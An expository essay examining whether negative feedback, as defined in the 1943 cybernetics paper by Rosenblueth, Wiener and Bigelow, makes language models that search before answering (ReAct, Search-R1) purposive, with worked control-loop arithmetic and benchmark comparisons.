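# Does feedback make a searching language model purposive? The cybernetic definition and its limits

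## What is negative feedback, and why was it linked to purpose?

Negative feedback is control in which the gap between the present state and a goal state drives action that reduces the gap. A heater with a thermostat and a ship's steering engine both work this way. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used this idea to define purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They classed behaviour as teleological when negative feedback from a goal controls it, in animals and machines alike. Their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in both.

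Some language models, programs that produce text, now choose their own search queries and read the results. Suppose a model's first search returns a useless result, so it tries another query. Is this behaviour purposive, and if so, is it purposive because of the feedback?

### The loop and its arithmetic

Suppose someone wants a room at 20 degrees, the reference value. A thermometer is the sensor, and a controller subtracts the temperature it measures from the reference value to get the error. The heater then produces heat in proportion to the error. A draught is a disturbance because it would pull the room away from 20 degrees if nothing opposed it. The system is a loop because the heat changes the room's temperature, the thermometer measures the new temperature, and that reading determines how much heat comes next.

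If the controller acts once every few minutes, one line describes the whole process:

next temperature = present temperature + K × error − heat lost to the draught

K is the gain, the number of degrees of heating that the controller orders for each degree of error. (To keep the sums simple, let the unit cool the room when the error is negative.) Subtracting both sides from the reference value gives a rule for the error alone:

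next error = (1 − K) × present error + heat lost to the draught

With the room at 15 degrees, the error is 5. If K is 0.5 and there is no draught, the heater adds 2.5 degrees, which halves the error to 2.5. The error halves again at each later step, approaching zero. Other values of the gain K give very different results.

| Gain and draught | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
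| K = 0.5, no draught | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| K = 1.5, no draught | 5 | −2.5 | 1.25 | −0.63 | 0.31 |
| K = 2.5, no draught | 5 | −7.5 | 11.25 | −16.88 | 25.31 |
| K = −0.5, no draught | 5 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 16.88 | 25.31 |
| K = 0.5, draught of 1 degree a step | 5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.38 | 2.19 |

At K = 1.5 the room overshoots its target but still settles. At K = 2.5 each correction is so large that it creates a bigger error on the other side, and the temperature swings more and more widely. The course notes in MIT's *Introduction to Feedback System Design* (2016) show that, for a cargo crane that obeys the same equation, the error dies away only if K is between 0 and 2. It shrinks without overshoot if K is below 1 and disappears in a single step if K is exactly 1.

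A negative K makes the feedback positive, so the controller cools a room that is already too cold and the error keeps growing in the same direction. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker also creates positive feedback, which produces a howl. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, gives the example of a useless toilet tank that fills itself when it already holds too much water. The errors at K = −0.5 are the same size as those at K = 2.5, but at K = −0.5 the controller pushes the wrong way, while at K = 2.5 it pushes the right way much too hard.

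The simple rule cannot fully correct for the draught. At K = 0.5, with one degree lost at every step, the error settles at 2, because the heater needs an error of 2 to supply the one degree that the draught removes. In general, the leftover error is the disturbance divided by K, so a higher gain leaves a smaller error, up to the point where the loop starts to swing. Engineers can remove the leftover error by adding a response to accumulated past error, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary for a control textbook, lists as integral action. An ordinary household thermostat uses the same loop more crudely, usually switching the furnace fully on or fully off, with a small margin around the setting.

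Open-loop control runs without sensing the effects of its own action. An example is a timer that replaces the feedback controller and adds one degree of heat at every step. Against a steady draught that removes one degree per step, the timer does better than the feedback controller. Its heat cancels the loss exactly, so a room that starts at 20 degrees stays there, while the feedback controller leaves the room at 18. If the draught doubles, the room on the timer loses a degree at every step and is at 10 degrees after ten steps (a real room would stop cooling when it reached the temperature outside). The room under feedback settles at 16. Boyd, in *Feedback control systems*, gives a similar comparison for an electrically heated plate with a target of 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Five watts of unexpected heat put the open-loop plate 5 degrees off target. With a feedback gain of 10 watts per degree,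 the error is 0.45 degrees.

The drawback of feedback is that it depends on the sensor, so a false reading directly affects the action. MIT's notes describe a robot that must stop one metre from a wall. If it runs on a timer, larger wheels will carry it too far. If it stops when a light sensor registers a set brightness from a lamp on the wall, the size of the wheels makes no difference, but a brighter lamp will make it stop too early.

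Whether behaviour counts as open or closed loop also depends on how long one observes it. A footballer cannot correct the ball in flight, so a single kick is open loop. Over many kicks, the player learns to aim better by watching where the ball goes. According to the notes, this is a use of feedback that engineers have not traditionally counted as feedback control, though machine learning is changing their view.

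Delay can make a loop fail to settle even when its gain is sensible. With K set to 1, a loop without delay closes the gap in one step. If the thermometer instead gives the temperature from one step ago, the errors from a steady start run 5, 0, −5, −5, 0, 5, and the cycle repeats forever. MIT's *Designing Control Systems* (2011) contains the same six-step oscillation, for a robot that controls its distance from a wall. The oscillation continues because the controller keeps correcting an error that has already changed. If a correction comes late enough, it pushes in the direction the quantity is already moving, so a loop designed for negative feedback can become, in the words of Rosenblueth and colleagues, "positive instead of negative for certain frequencies of oscillation".

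### From gunnery to the clinic

Machines that used negative feedback existed long before the 1940s. James Watt's governor, which slows a steam engine when it runs too fast, dates from 1788, and James Clerk Maxwell published an analysis of governors in 1868. The new idea in the 1940s was to compare such machines with the movement of living things, and it came out of work on a gunnery problem.

In September 1940 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, volunteered for American war research. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) explains that the shell could take up to 20 seconds to arrive, so a gunner who aimed at the plane's present position was sure to miss. The device used radar to track a plane for some tens of seconds, then extrapolated its path from how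 it had been moving. It never made useful predictions more than a couple of seconds ahead. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, judges that the project "was not a success", and Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, concedes that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight.

Work on the gun left its designers in the habit of describing people and machines in the same terms, because the mathematics had to cover both the gunner, who was part of the gun's control system, and the pilot, who was part of the target. The gun has to follow a moving target, whereas a heater holds a temperature steady. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback* calls the first kind of system a tracking or servo system and the second a regulator. Wiener and Bigelow came to think that voluntary movement also uses feedback. In Wiener's example, a person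 wills to pick up a pencil, without willing the contraction of any particular muscle. The movement then proceeds so that the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up shrinks at each stage. This is roughly the heater's rule, with distance in place of temperature.

If a feedback loop controls movement, movement should fail in the same way as other feedback systems. Wiener knew that when the feedback in a ship's steering engine is too abrupt, the rudder overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, until the mechanism breaks down. He and Bigelow therefore asked Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness makes patients overshoot and oscillate uncontrollably when they try to pick something up. Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School who had worked with Walter Cannon on the body's self-regulation, answered at once that there was such an illness. Physicians called it purpose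 tremor and often associated it with injury to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. A patient with purpose tremor shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills.

Wiener later compared this man to a patient with tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that damages the pathways carrying sensation from the legs. The tabes patient's muscles are sound, but he watches his feet as he walks and falls if blindfolded. He has lost much of the sensory feedback from his legs, while the patient with the tremor still receives feedback but seems to use it poorly.

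Wiener called the tremor "a most significant confirmation" of the feedback hypothesis. Together the two patients support the idea that movement depends on signals returning from the limbs. The tremor alone supports less than Wiener and his colleagues concluded from it, because either too much gain or too much delay can make a loop oscillate, and an observer cannot tell which is at fault by watching a hand swing. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback mechanisms of purposeful movement. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve reaching*, found that the patients' feedback gain matched that of healthy people but their responses lagged substantially more. They relate the difference to the brain's prediction of what a movement will do before sensory feedback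 arrives. A later study, *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, measured a visual feedback delay of 144 milliseconds in patients and 123 in controls. The patients also had a smaller gain, which the paper suggests may help them track a target and may not be a deficit. These results fit the wartime comparison with a badly tuned loop fairly well, but the problem looks more like bad timing than the "excessive feedback" Wiener had in mind.

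### A cause that comes after its effect

The comparison mattered outside physiology because many scientists then distrusted talk of purpose. Explaining a movement by its goal seems to mean explaining it by something that has not happened yet. If a man raises his arm to drink, and the drink is the cause, then the cause comes after its effect. If he spills the water, the supposed cause never occurs, although his arm still went up. Older philosophy called a goal used as an explanation a "final cause", and the idea put teleology at odds with determinism. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that teleology fell into disrepute chiefly because it implied a cause that came after its effect. They regret that scientists, in dismissing teleology, also stopped recognising the importance of purpose.

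A feedback loop suggests how behavior can be directed at a future state without being caused by it. At every step, the heater's output depends on the current setting and the current sensor reading. The room's temperature an hour from now has no effect on it. If someone opens a window and the room never reaches 20 degrees, the heater still responds to the present difference between the setting and the reading. It still makes sense to describe the heater as working to bring the room to 20 degrees, and the description is useful because it allows a good guess at what the heater will do in a draught that nobody has tried yet.

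*The Things We Do* credits the three men with answering the worry about backward causation by saying that present causes have present effects and that the causation runs in a circle. But their 1943 paper put causality beyond its scope, held that purposefulness is independent of it, and recommended studying purpose without taking up the problem of causality. The circle appears in Wiener's 1948 book, where he describes processes that pass from the nervous system into the muscles and re-enter the nervous system through the sense organs. So the answer is partly one that Wiener and later readers drew from the paper.

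That answer removes an objection to purpose, but Wiener wanted much more from it. According to Najafi and Galison, he came to think that when a person crosses a room towards a narrow door, making small corrections on the way, the intention to go through the door is the self-correcting motion itself. This does not follow from the arithmetic. A reader can accept every number in the table above and still deny that a heater has any purpose. Even if purposive behaviour needs no cause in the future, it may need something besides a feedback loop.

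## What does the 1943 definition require?

The 1943 definition requires more than a feedback loop. Rosenblueth and colleagues first ask whether the behaving object supplies its own energy and whether it has a goal, and they consider feedback only when the answer to both is yes.

### Inputs and outputs only

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purpose using what it calls the behaviouristic method, in which an observer studies an object from outside. The observer separates the object as far as possible from its surroundings, then examines its output and how that output relates to its input. Output is any change the object produces in the surroundings, and input is any outside event that changes the object in any way. The observer ignores what the object consists of and how its parts fit together. In the contrasting functional method, the observer looks mainly at the object's inner structure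 and treats the surroundings as incidental.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, describe a car following a man along a road in order to run him down (quoted in *The Things We Do*). They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls steered the car instead of a human driver. On the behaviouristic method, it makes no difference, as long as the car swerves in the same way when the man swerves.

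The method suits anyone who wants one account of animals and machines, because the two have little in common internally. Rosenblueth and colleagues list many differences. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, while machines are mostly metal. The fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses a second, while machines easily reach a million. A television receiver builds its picture one point at a time, very fast, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at once. Seen from outside, the broad classes of behaviour are the same in both, and only narrow classes are unique to one or the other. No machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and no known organism rolls on wheels. Rosenblueth and colleagues said only that no difference in kind had appeared so far, not that the two must always share a method of study.

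In *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in living things, Nahas (2025) cites a 1945 paper in which two of the three men wrote that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. He also connects their approach with philosophers and psychologists, such as Ralph Barton Perry and Edward Tolman, who already treated purpose as a kind of behaviour. Wiener had known Perry and Tolman as a graduate student at Harvard.

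### Energy and a goal

In the paper, "behaviour" means any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. That includes a stone warming in the sun, so the term is too broad to be useful until adjectives narrow it.

The classification first separates active from passive behaviour by the source of the output's energy. In active behaviour, the object is the source. It may have stored energy that came from outside, but the input does not power the output directly. In passive behaviour, either all the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws an object, or the object controls energy that stays outside it throughout, as a soaring bird does.

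Whether an object's behaviour counts as active or passive can depend on where the observer draws the object's boundary. A household thermostat is a switch, and the furnace makes the heat. The thermostat alone is passive because the energy it controls remains outside it, but the thermostat and furnace together are active. A strict reader could also call a motor plugged into the mains passive, since its energy arrives from outside as it runs. This is hardly the intended reading, so it is more sensible to take the test as requiring only that the incoming signal not also supply the power. A torpedo steered by the sound of a ship meets this requirement because its own motor drives it.

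Active behaviour then divides into purposeful and purposeless, or random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a target-seeking torpedo, this is contact with the target, and for a man drinking, it is the glass at his mouth. The thermostat, which later writers made the standard example, does not appear in the 1943 paper and fits the definition less well. A room at 20 degrees is not obviously in any relation of time or place to something else. To apply the definition, one has to treat the room as the other object and stretch "correlation" to cover a match between its temperature and the setting.

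Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines are purposeful and gave three counterexamples. A roulette wheel is designed to produce results without purpose. A clock has a purpose for its maker and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition, since its hands reach twelve and carry on. A gun may be used for a definite purpose, but reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself performs, because it can also be fired at random. They call the torpedo, by contrast, "intrinsically purposeful", and say that engineers coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines.

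Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave no procedure for telling when behaviour may be interpreted as having a goal, and they called the definition vague and "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept of purpose because of voluntary action. They argued that a person acting voluntarily selects a purpose, not a set of muscle movements, as in Wiener's pencil example, and that this is a physiological fact rather than a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They added that physiologists had failed to explain voluntary movement because an experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain sets off the outgoing pathways without setting off a purpose.

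This defence is hard to reconcile with the method, because an observer cannot record awareness of one's own voluntary acts, or what happens in the motor cortex, as an output. It also doesn't apply to the torpedo, which has no such awareness as far as anyone knows. For machines, the definition therefore depends on the word "intrinsically". The plainest outward difference between a torpedo and a gun is that the torpedo turns when the target moves, but that is a test for feedback, which was meant to be a separate division.

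### The snake and the cat

Rosenblueth and colleagues divide purposeful behaviour into feedback and non-feedback, and call only the feedback kind "teleological". Engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the wide sense, some of a machine's output energy returns to it as input, as in an electrical amplifier, where it adds to the original signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant the narrower sense, negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrict output that would otherwise overshoot it.

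In non-feedback behaviour, no signals from the goal change what the object does once the behaviour has begun. For example, a snake may strike at a frog without receiving any visual or other signal from it after the movement starts. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that the strike is probably too fast for a nerve impulse to travel from the retina through the central nervous system to the muscles in time to alter the movement. This argument relies on the snake's inner structure, which their method leaves out. An observer could settle the question from outside by moving the frog just after the strike begins. If the snake still lands where the frog was, no signal from the frog corrected the strike.

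"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further divides feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and there is no evidence that it predicts where a moving source is heading. A cat starting after a running mouse heads for where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction because the cat foresees one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order, though the paper does not specify which further paths the archer must foresee.

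An object's senses limit how much it can predict. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow held that prediction requires information about time and at least one direction in space. On their account, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it information only about distance, through the strength of the scent. Internal organisation also limits prediction. They guessed that a rat or a dog could not manage prediction of the third or fourth order, and thought this might be part of what separates human behaviour from that of other mammals.

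Whether behaviour is teleological does not depend on prediction, so the amoeba qualifies as fully as the cat. Prediction interested Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow because it offered a way to arrange increasingly complex tests of what organisms can do. They admitted that each division in their classification picks out one interesting feature somewhat arbitrarily. Behaviour could equally well be divided into continuous and discontinuous, or by whether output is proportional to input.

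### One sentence, two readings

Later summaries often shorten these definitions to the claim that purpose is negative feedback. Pickering says that the anti-aircraft work led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early cybernetics paper, uses "purposeful" and "teleological" as synonyms. This is wrong under the definitions above, which count behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a goal, and as teleological only if it is also controlled by negative feedback. The snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological, because no feedback guides it.

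The summary does have a basis in the text. Just before the snake example, Rosenblueth and colleagues write, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." Their reason is that reaching a goal requires some signals from the goal "at some time". Read literally, the claim rules out purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet they define such behaviour immediately afterwards.

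Whether the snake's strike involves feedback depends on when the signal has to arrive. If the frog is 30 centimetres away, the snake judges its distance and direction by sight, then strikes. Light from the frog directed the strike, so in one sense the snake used a signal from the goal. But if the frog hops 10 centimetres to one side during the strike, the snake doesn't correct its course and misses by 10 centimetres, so in another sense there was no feedback.

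The feedback criterion counts behaviour as purposive if negative feedback from a goal controls it. On the broad reading, a signal from the goal need only direct the behaviour at some time, even if only at its start. On the narrow reading, signals from the goal must correct the behaviour while it is under way. The snake's strike meets the criterion only on the broad reading.

Nahas explains the apparent inconsistency in much this way. He thinks the word "feedback" changes meaning. In purposive behaviour generally, a signal from the goal merely initiates the behaviour, while in teleological behaviour, negative feedback continuously adjusts it. This accounts well for the snake and is probably the most charitable reading of the passage. But it means that the three men departed almost at once from their stated usage. They had just said they would use "feedback" only in the strict sense, and a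 single look before the strike does not qualify because it does not hold back output that would otherwise overshoot.

The explanation does not fit another example, which the paper places beside the snake: a machine that is insensitive to light but that someone sets to hit a luminous target. No signal from the target ever reaches this machine. If a signal from the target directed it at some time, the signal went to the person who aimed it. The same is true of a gun aimed at the target, and the paper denies that a gun has a purpose of its own. The broad reading therefore needs a further condition, that the signals reach the thing they direct. This condition excludes both the gun and the light-insensitive machine.

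The stone-thrower example raises a different problem. Nothing can correct the stone after it leaves the hand, so by the standard applied to the snake, the throw lacks feedback, at least from the moment of release. Yet the throw is an example of prediction, which the classification includes only as a type of feedback behaviour. The example makes sense if the behaviour includes the thrower's tracking of the target before release, or a series of throws in which each miss improves the next. By the same reasoning, a snake that misses, looks again and strikes again would also count as using feedback. A verdict on the narrow reading therefore means little unless it specifies where the behaviour begins and ends.

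| Example | Has a goal of its own? | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel, clock, gun | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Machine aimed at a lamp but insensitive to light | Yes, according to the paper | Fails, if the signal must reach the machine | Fails | Not classified |
| Snake striking at a frog | Yes | Passes | Fails | Not classified |
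| Amoeba following a source | Yes | Passes | Passes | None |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Yes | Passes | Passes | Depends on its design |
| Cat chasing a mouse | Yes | Passes | Passes | First order |

The narrow reading is the one that matches the official definition of "teleological". At the end of the paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues restrict the term to purposeful reactions controlled by the error, which they define as the difference between the object's state "at any time" and the final state. An object that registers the error only once does not fit this definition. The correction need not be continuous, though they describe the usual case that way. They define non-feedback behaviour by the absence of any signal that changes the activity while it is under way, so an object that checks its error occasionally and acts on the result does have feedback.

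### Purpose without causality

The paper ends with a claim that has puzzled readers, that purposefulness as defined there "is quite independent of causality, initial or final". Part of the meaning is clear. A goal is a final state, and the definition doesn't make that state the cause of the behaviour that leads to it. Purpose is also compatible with determinism. A torpedo's course may follow entirely from physical law and still be teleological, because the opposite of teleological behaviour is non-teleological behaviour, and both are deterministic wherever determinism holds.

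But the claim that purposefulness is independent of causality is much stronger than the claim that it does not run backwards in time, and Nahas calls it "unnecessarily radical". He considers three possible readings. The first is that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were contrasting causes that run in a line with causes that run in a circle, as in a feedback loop. Nahas objects that the claim is about purposefulness, which on their definition need not involve a loop. The second is that talk of purpose only describes behaviour and does not explain it, a view that the biologist Colin Pittendrigh later took. Nahas finds this more plausible, since they recommend a study of purpose that avoids problems of causality, but he thinks it depends on what they meant by "causality". He favours the third reading, that causes belong to the functional study of an object and purposes to the behaviouristic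 study, so that worrying about a goal acting backwards in time confuses two ways of looking at the same thing.

The closing sentence of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" supports his interpretation. It describes causality as a one-way "functional relationship" and says that teleology is concerned with behaviour, not functional relationships. The phrase might only mean that one quantity depends on another, as in mathematics, which would weaken the support. His interpretation also explains why Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could be so unconcerned with mechanism. Someone who studies the torpedo's wiring can give the causes of each turn, and someone who studies its track can say that it is after the ship, without the two accounts conflicting.

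The separation from causality works better for "purposeful" than for "teleological". In the narrow sense, behaviour is teleological if it is controlled by error, which means that a different error would have produced different behaviour. On any ordinary understanding of causes, that is a causal claim about the relation between inputs and outputs. An observer can test it without knowing the wiring, by moving the target and watching the object's track. Watching the track without moving the target may not be enough, because a torpedo running straight at a stationary ship looks the same whether it is homing or was simply aimed well.

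### The compass needle

In the 1943 scheme, only active behaviour could be purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this restriction in 1950, in a paper answering criticisms by the philosopher Richard Taylor. According to Nahas, they revised the classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass or a weighted roulette. A compass needle comes to rest in a definite relation to the earth's magnetic field, so it has a final condition, but the field supplies the energy that turns it.

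The roulette is a curious choice, since it earlier served as the model of purposelessness. It was a poor example even then, because the 1943 test divides only active behavior into purposeful and random, and a wheel spun by hand is passive. If someone adds a weight to one side, the wheel tends to stop in one position, and an observer can interpret its movement as directed there, though nothing else about the wheel has changed.

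The revision suited the direction that cybernetics was taking. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* treated energy as immaterial to the problem and described what went round the circuit as information. But the revision also made the definition less restrictive. When a compass needle is pushed a little off north, the turning force grows with the displacement and acts against it, much as the heater's output grew with the error in the room. The needle has no sensor, and the magnetic field both gives it a direction and pushes it. The torpedo steers by a signal, and a separate motor provides the force. The old requirement that an object supply its own energy indirectly preserved that distinction. Without that requirement, there is less to stop an observer from finding feedback wherever something settles into a resting place.

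### Four conditions

Behaviour must meet four conditions to be teleological in the full 1943 sense. The broad reading, tightened to exclude the blind machine, requires only the first three. The 1950 revision no longer requires the first condition for purpose.

1. **The object supplies the energy of its output.** The input may steer the object but must not drive it. The observer has to say what the object includes, since a thermostat without its furnace fails.
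2. **There is a final condition related to another object or event.** It must be possible to name a state in which the behaviour would be complete, which nobody can do for a clock.
3. **Signals from the goal reach the object.** It is not enough that they reach whoever built or aimed it.
4. **The error controls the behaviour so as to reduce itself.** If someone moves the goal or knocks the object off course while the behaviour is under way, the object's next action changes in the direction that closes the gap.

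## What does a language model do when it searches before answering?

Testing a language model against these conditions requires knowing what it produces, what comes back to it and when it stops. Each time the model runs, it takes a stretch of text and produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of each possible token depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Software adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the result, so an answer of 100 tokens takes 100 runs.

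A language model's context is the text it can read each time it runs. At first, the context holds only some instructions and the user's question. The model cannot open a web page, but it can produce a tool call, which is text that the surrounding software treats as a command, such as a search query. A searching model is a language model that chooses its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer.

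### The search loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the search loop as a short algorithm. The instructions tell the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to wrap any query in one pair of markers and to wrap its final answer in another. When the model closes a query, it stops producing tokens, and the software sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the context. The model then continues from the longer context and may search again. When it closes an answer, the process ends. If its text contains neither a query nor an answer, the software adds the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and runs the model again. Each pass counts towards a fixed limit, so the process can also end without an answer.

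Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe such systems in the vocabulary of cybernetics. They treat the context as the state of the system, the model as the regulator and the tool result as the feedback signal, though whether this is negative feedback in the 1943 sense is a further question. For software that simply adds each result to the end of the text, their description comes down to two lines:

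action at step t: drawn from π_θ(· | context at step t)

context at step t + 1 = context at step t + action + result

Here π_θ is the model with weights θ. It gives each possible action a probability that depends on the context. The context has a step number, but θ doesn't because the weights stay the same from the first query to the answer.

Only text, therefore, passes from one search to the next. DSPy's *ReAct and ReActV2*, the documentation of a programming library for building such systems, describes two designs. In the older one, each pass adds the model's reasoning, the name of the tool, the query and its result to a stored record, and the software sends the updated record back to the model. If the software deleted the first search result, that result could affect later queries only through what the model had already written about it. The simple heater responded only to the latest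 temperature, while a searching model has all its earlier queries and results in its context, as long as the software keeps them there.

### A failed search in three steps

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early searching system that is a simple example of the loop. The system connected PaLM-540B, a Google language model, to Wikipedia through three commands. "Search" returns the first five sentences of the page with a given title, or suggests similar titles if there is no such page. "Lookup" returns the next sentence containing a given phrase on that page, and "finish" submits an answer.

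Between commands the model writes "thoughts", passages of reasoning that the software does not execute. A thought returns no result, but it joins the context and so can affect the next command. *ReAct* (2022), a blog post by two of the researchers, Yao and Cao, describes thoughts as affecting "the internal state of the model". It also describes the model as frozen, meaning that its weights do not change, so the lasting change must be in the context.

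One of the published traces deals with this question: which documentary is about Finnish rock groups, *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture*?

| Step | Thought | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for both titles and find which one is about Finnish rock groups | Search "Adam Clayton Powell" | No page found; seven similar titles, including "Adam Clayton Powell (film)" |
| 2 | To find the documentary, search for the film | Search "Adam Clayton Powell (film)" | A 1989 American documentary about an African-American politician |
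| 3 | This film is not about Finnish rock groups, so the answer must be the other one | Finish with "The Saimaa Gesture" | None; the process ends |

The search in step 1 fails. In step 2, the model corrects the query by adding "film" in brackets, using the exact title from the list that the failed search returned. In step 3, it reaches the answer by elimination. The model planned in its first thought to search for *The Saimaa Gesture* but never does, so the answer depends on the question's assumption that one of the two films fits.

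Yao and colleagues wrote this trace by hand as an example for the model to follow, so it is not evidence that the model behaves this way. They also print a trace the model produced when asked what other device can control the program the Apple Remote was originally designed to work with. They classify the third thought in that trace as handling an exception and adjusting the plan. When they removed the thoughts from the examples, the model took three actions on the same question and then failed to give the right answer.

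A search can also fail without an error message. In another handwritten example, the question asks for the elevation of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends. The trace identifies that area as the High Plains. A search for that name returns a page that only lists two regions the name can refer to. The next query, "High Plains (United States)", returns the elevation. In step 1 of the table, the tool reports the failure. Here it returns an ordinary result, and only comparing that result with the question shows that it is not enough.

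### Worked examples, imitation and reward

Developers have produced this behaviour in several ways, including prompting, which ReAct used and which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Yao and colleagues put six handwritten examples of the behaviour into the context before each new question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The model then continued the pattern for up to seven steps. It gave the exact reference answer 27.4% of the time when it searched, compared with 28.7% when it answered directly. On a second task, checking whether claims were true, searching raised accuracy from 57.1% to 60.9%.

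WebGPT, which Nakano and colleagues described in 2021, relied instead on changing the model's weights. According to Yao and colleagues, it operated a web browser to answer complicated questions, and its training combined imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In imitation, developers record people doing the task and adjust the weights to make the recorded commands more likely. In the usual form of learning from human feedback, people say which of several outputs they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the first model's reward.

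The demonstrations can also come from another model. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 traces in which PaLM-540B reached the right answer and trained two smaller versions of PaLM on them. On HotpotQA, the trained version with 8 billion weights did better than the 62-billion version did with any kind of prompting, and the trained 62-billion version did better than the prompted 540-billion one.

Search-R1 needs no demonstrations. Its model attempts questions that have known answers, and a program rewards it when the final answer is right. Jin and colleagues tried two training algorithms. In GRPO, the model attempts the same question several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of five attempts end in the right answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.4. The successful attempts are 0.6 above the average and the others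 0.4 below it, so the program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the others less likely. PPO, which gave the main results, replaces the group average with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

Both algorithms include a penalty that stops the model from moving too far from its starting behaviour. They also skip the tokens from the search engine, since the model did not produce them. With these tokens skipped, a model with 7 billion weights trained with PPO gave the exact answer 43.1% of the time on average across seven sets of questions, compared with 34.3% when the training included them.

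### What the reward measures

The reward in Search-R1 is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. It does not measure whether the queries were sensible, whether the model used the results, or whether the results support the answer. In the GRPO example, a useless first query in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the query that found the answer. A model that ignored every result and answered correctly from memory would also get full reward.

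Yao and colleagues had already read samples of ReAct's traces on HotpotQA and found that this kind of score only loosely follows the quality of the work. Of 50 traces whose answers were scored as right, 6% contained false reasoning or invented facts. Of 50 scored as wrong, 29% had the right answer in words that did not match the reference. Some reference answers were also out of date. In one case, the searching model found a hotel's current size, but the hotel had grown since the compilers wrote the question, so the answer did not match the reference.

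The reward still changed how the model searched. During training, the model began calling the search engine more often, although nothing rewarded searching itself. This was probably because attempts with more searches led to right answers more often.

The reward is used only during training, to adjust the model's weights over many questions whose answers the trainers know. When someone asks the finished model a question, it may not have the answer. The only feedback it gets is the search results, which change its context rather than its weights, and it isn't told whether its answer matches a reference.

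### No search, one fixed search, and a searching model

A model can answer without searching, using only the question and what training has left in its weights. With one fixed search, the software sends the question itself to a search engine and adds the results to the context before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model reads the results but does not choose the query and cannot request another search.

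Jin and colleagues compared these arrangements using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The scores are the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| | No search | One fixed search | Searching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the query comes from | No query | The user's question | The model |
| What the context holds before the answer | The question | The question and one set of results | The question, the model's queries and reasoning, and all results so far |
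| Can a result change a later query? | No | No, there is no later query | Yes |
| What ends the process | An answer | An answer | An answer or the limit |
| Average score on seven sets of questions | 18.1% | 30.4% | 43.1% |
| Score on 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.0% | 23.5% | 38.2% |

Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA need more than one fact, and a fixed search did slightly worse on them than no search. The Colorado question suggests why, because it does not contain the words "High Plains" and a query copied from it may well miss the page that gives the elevation. A searching model can find that name in one result and use it in the next query.

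*ALR²* (2024) gives an example of how a model can go wrong when it gathers evidence only once. Given a question about the Apple Remote, the model first picked facts out of a long text and then reasoned from them. It found that the remote was designed for a media program called Front Row, but it also listed the Siri Remote as compatible with that program and gave "Siri Remote" as its answer. The right answer was the keyboard function keys. The model had not picked out the sentence about them, and the procedure had no step for going back to the text.

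The loop contributes less than the scores in the table suggest, because only the searching model had been trained on questions of this kind. When Jin and colleagues gave the model similar training without a search engine, it averaged 27.6%, so training alone could account for about nine of the 25 points separating the model without search from the searching model. The first two columns also use a different starting model, a version of Qwen that its developers had trained to follow instructions. A searching model built from that version averaged 38.5%.

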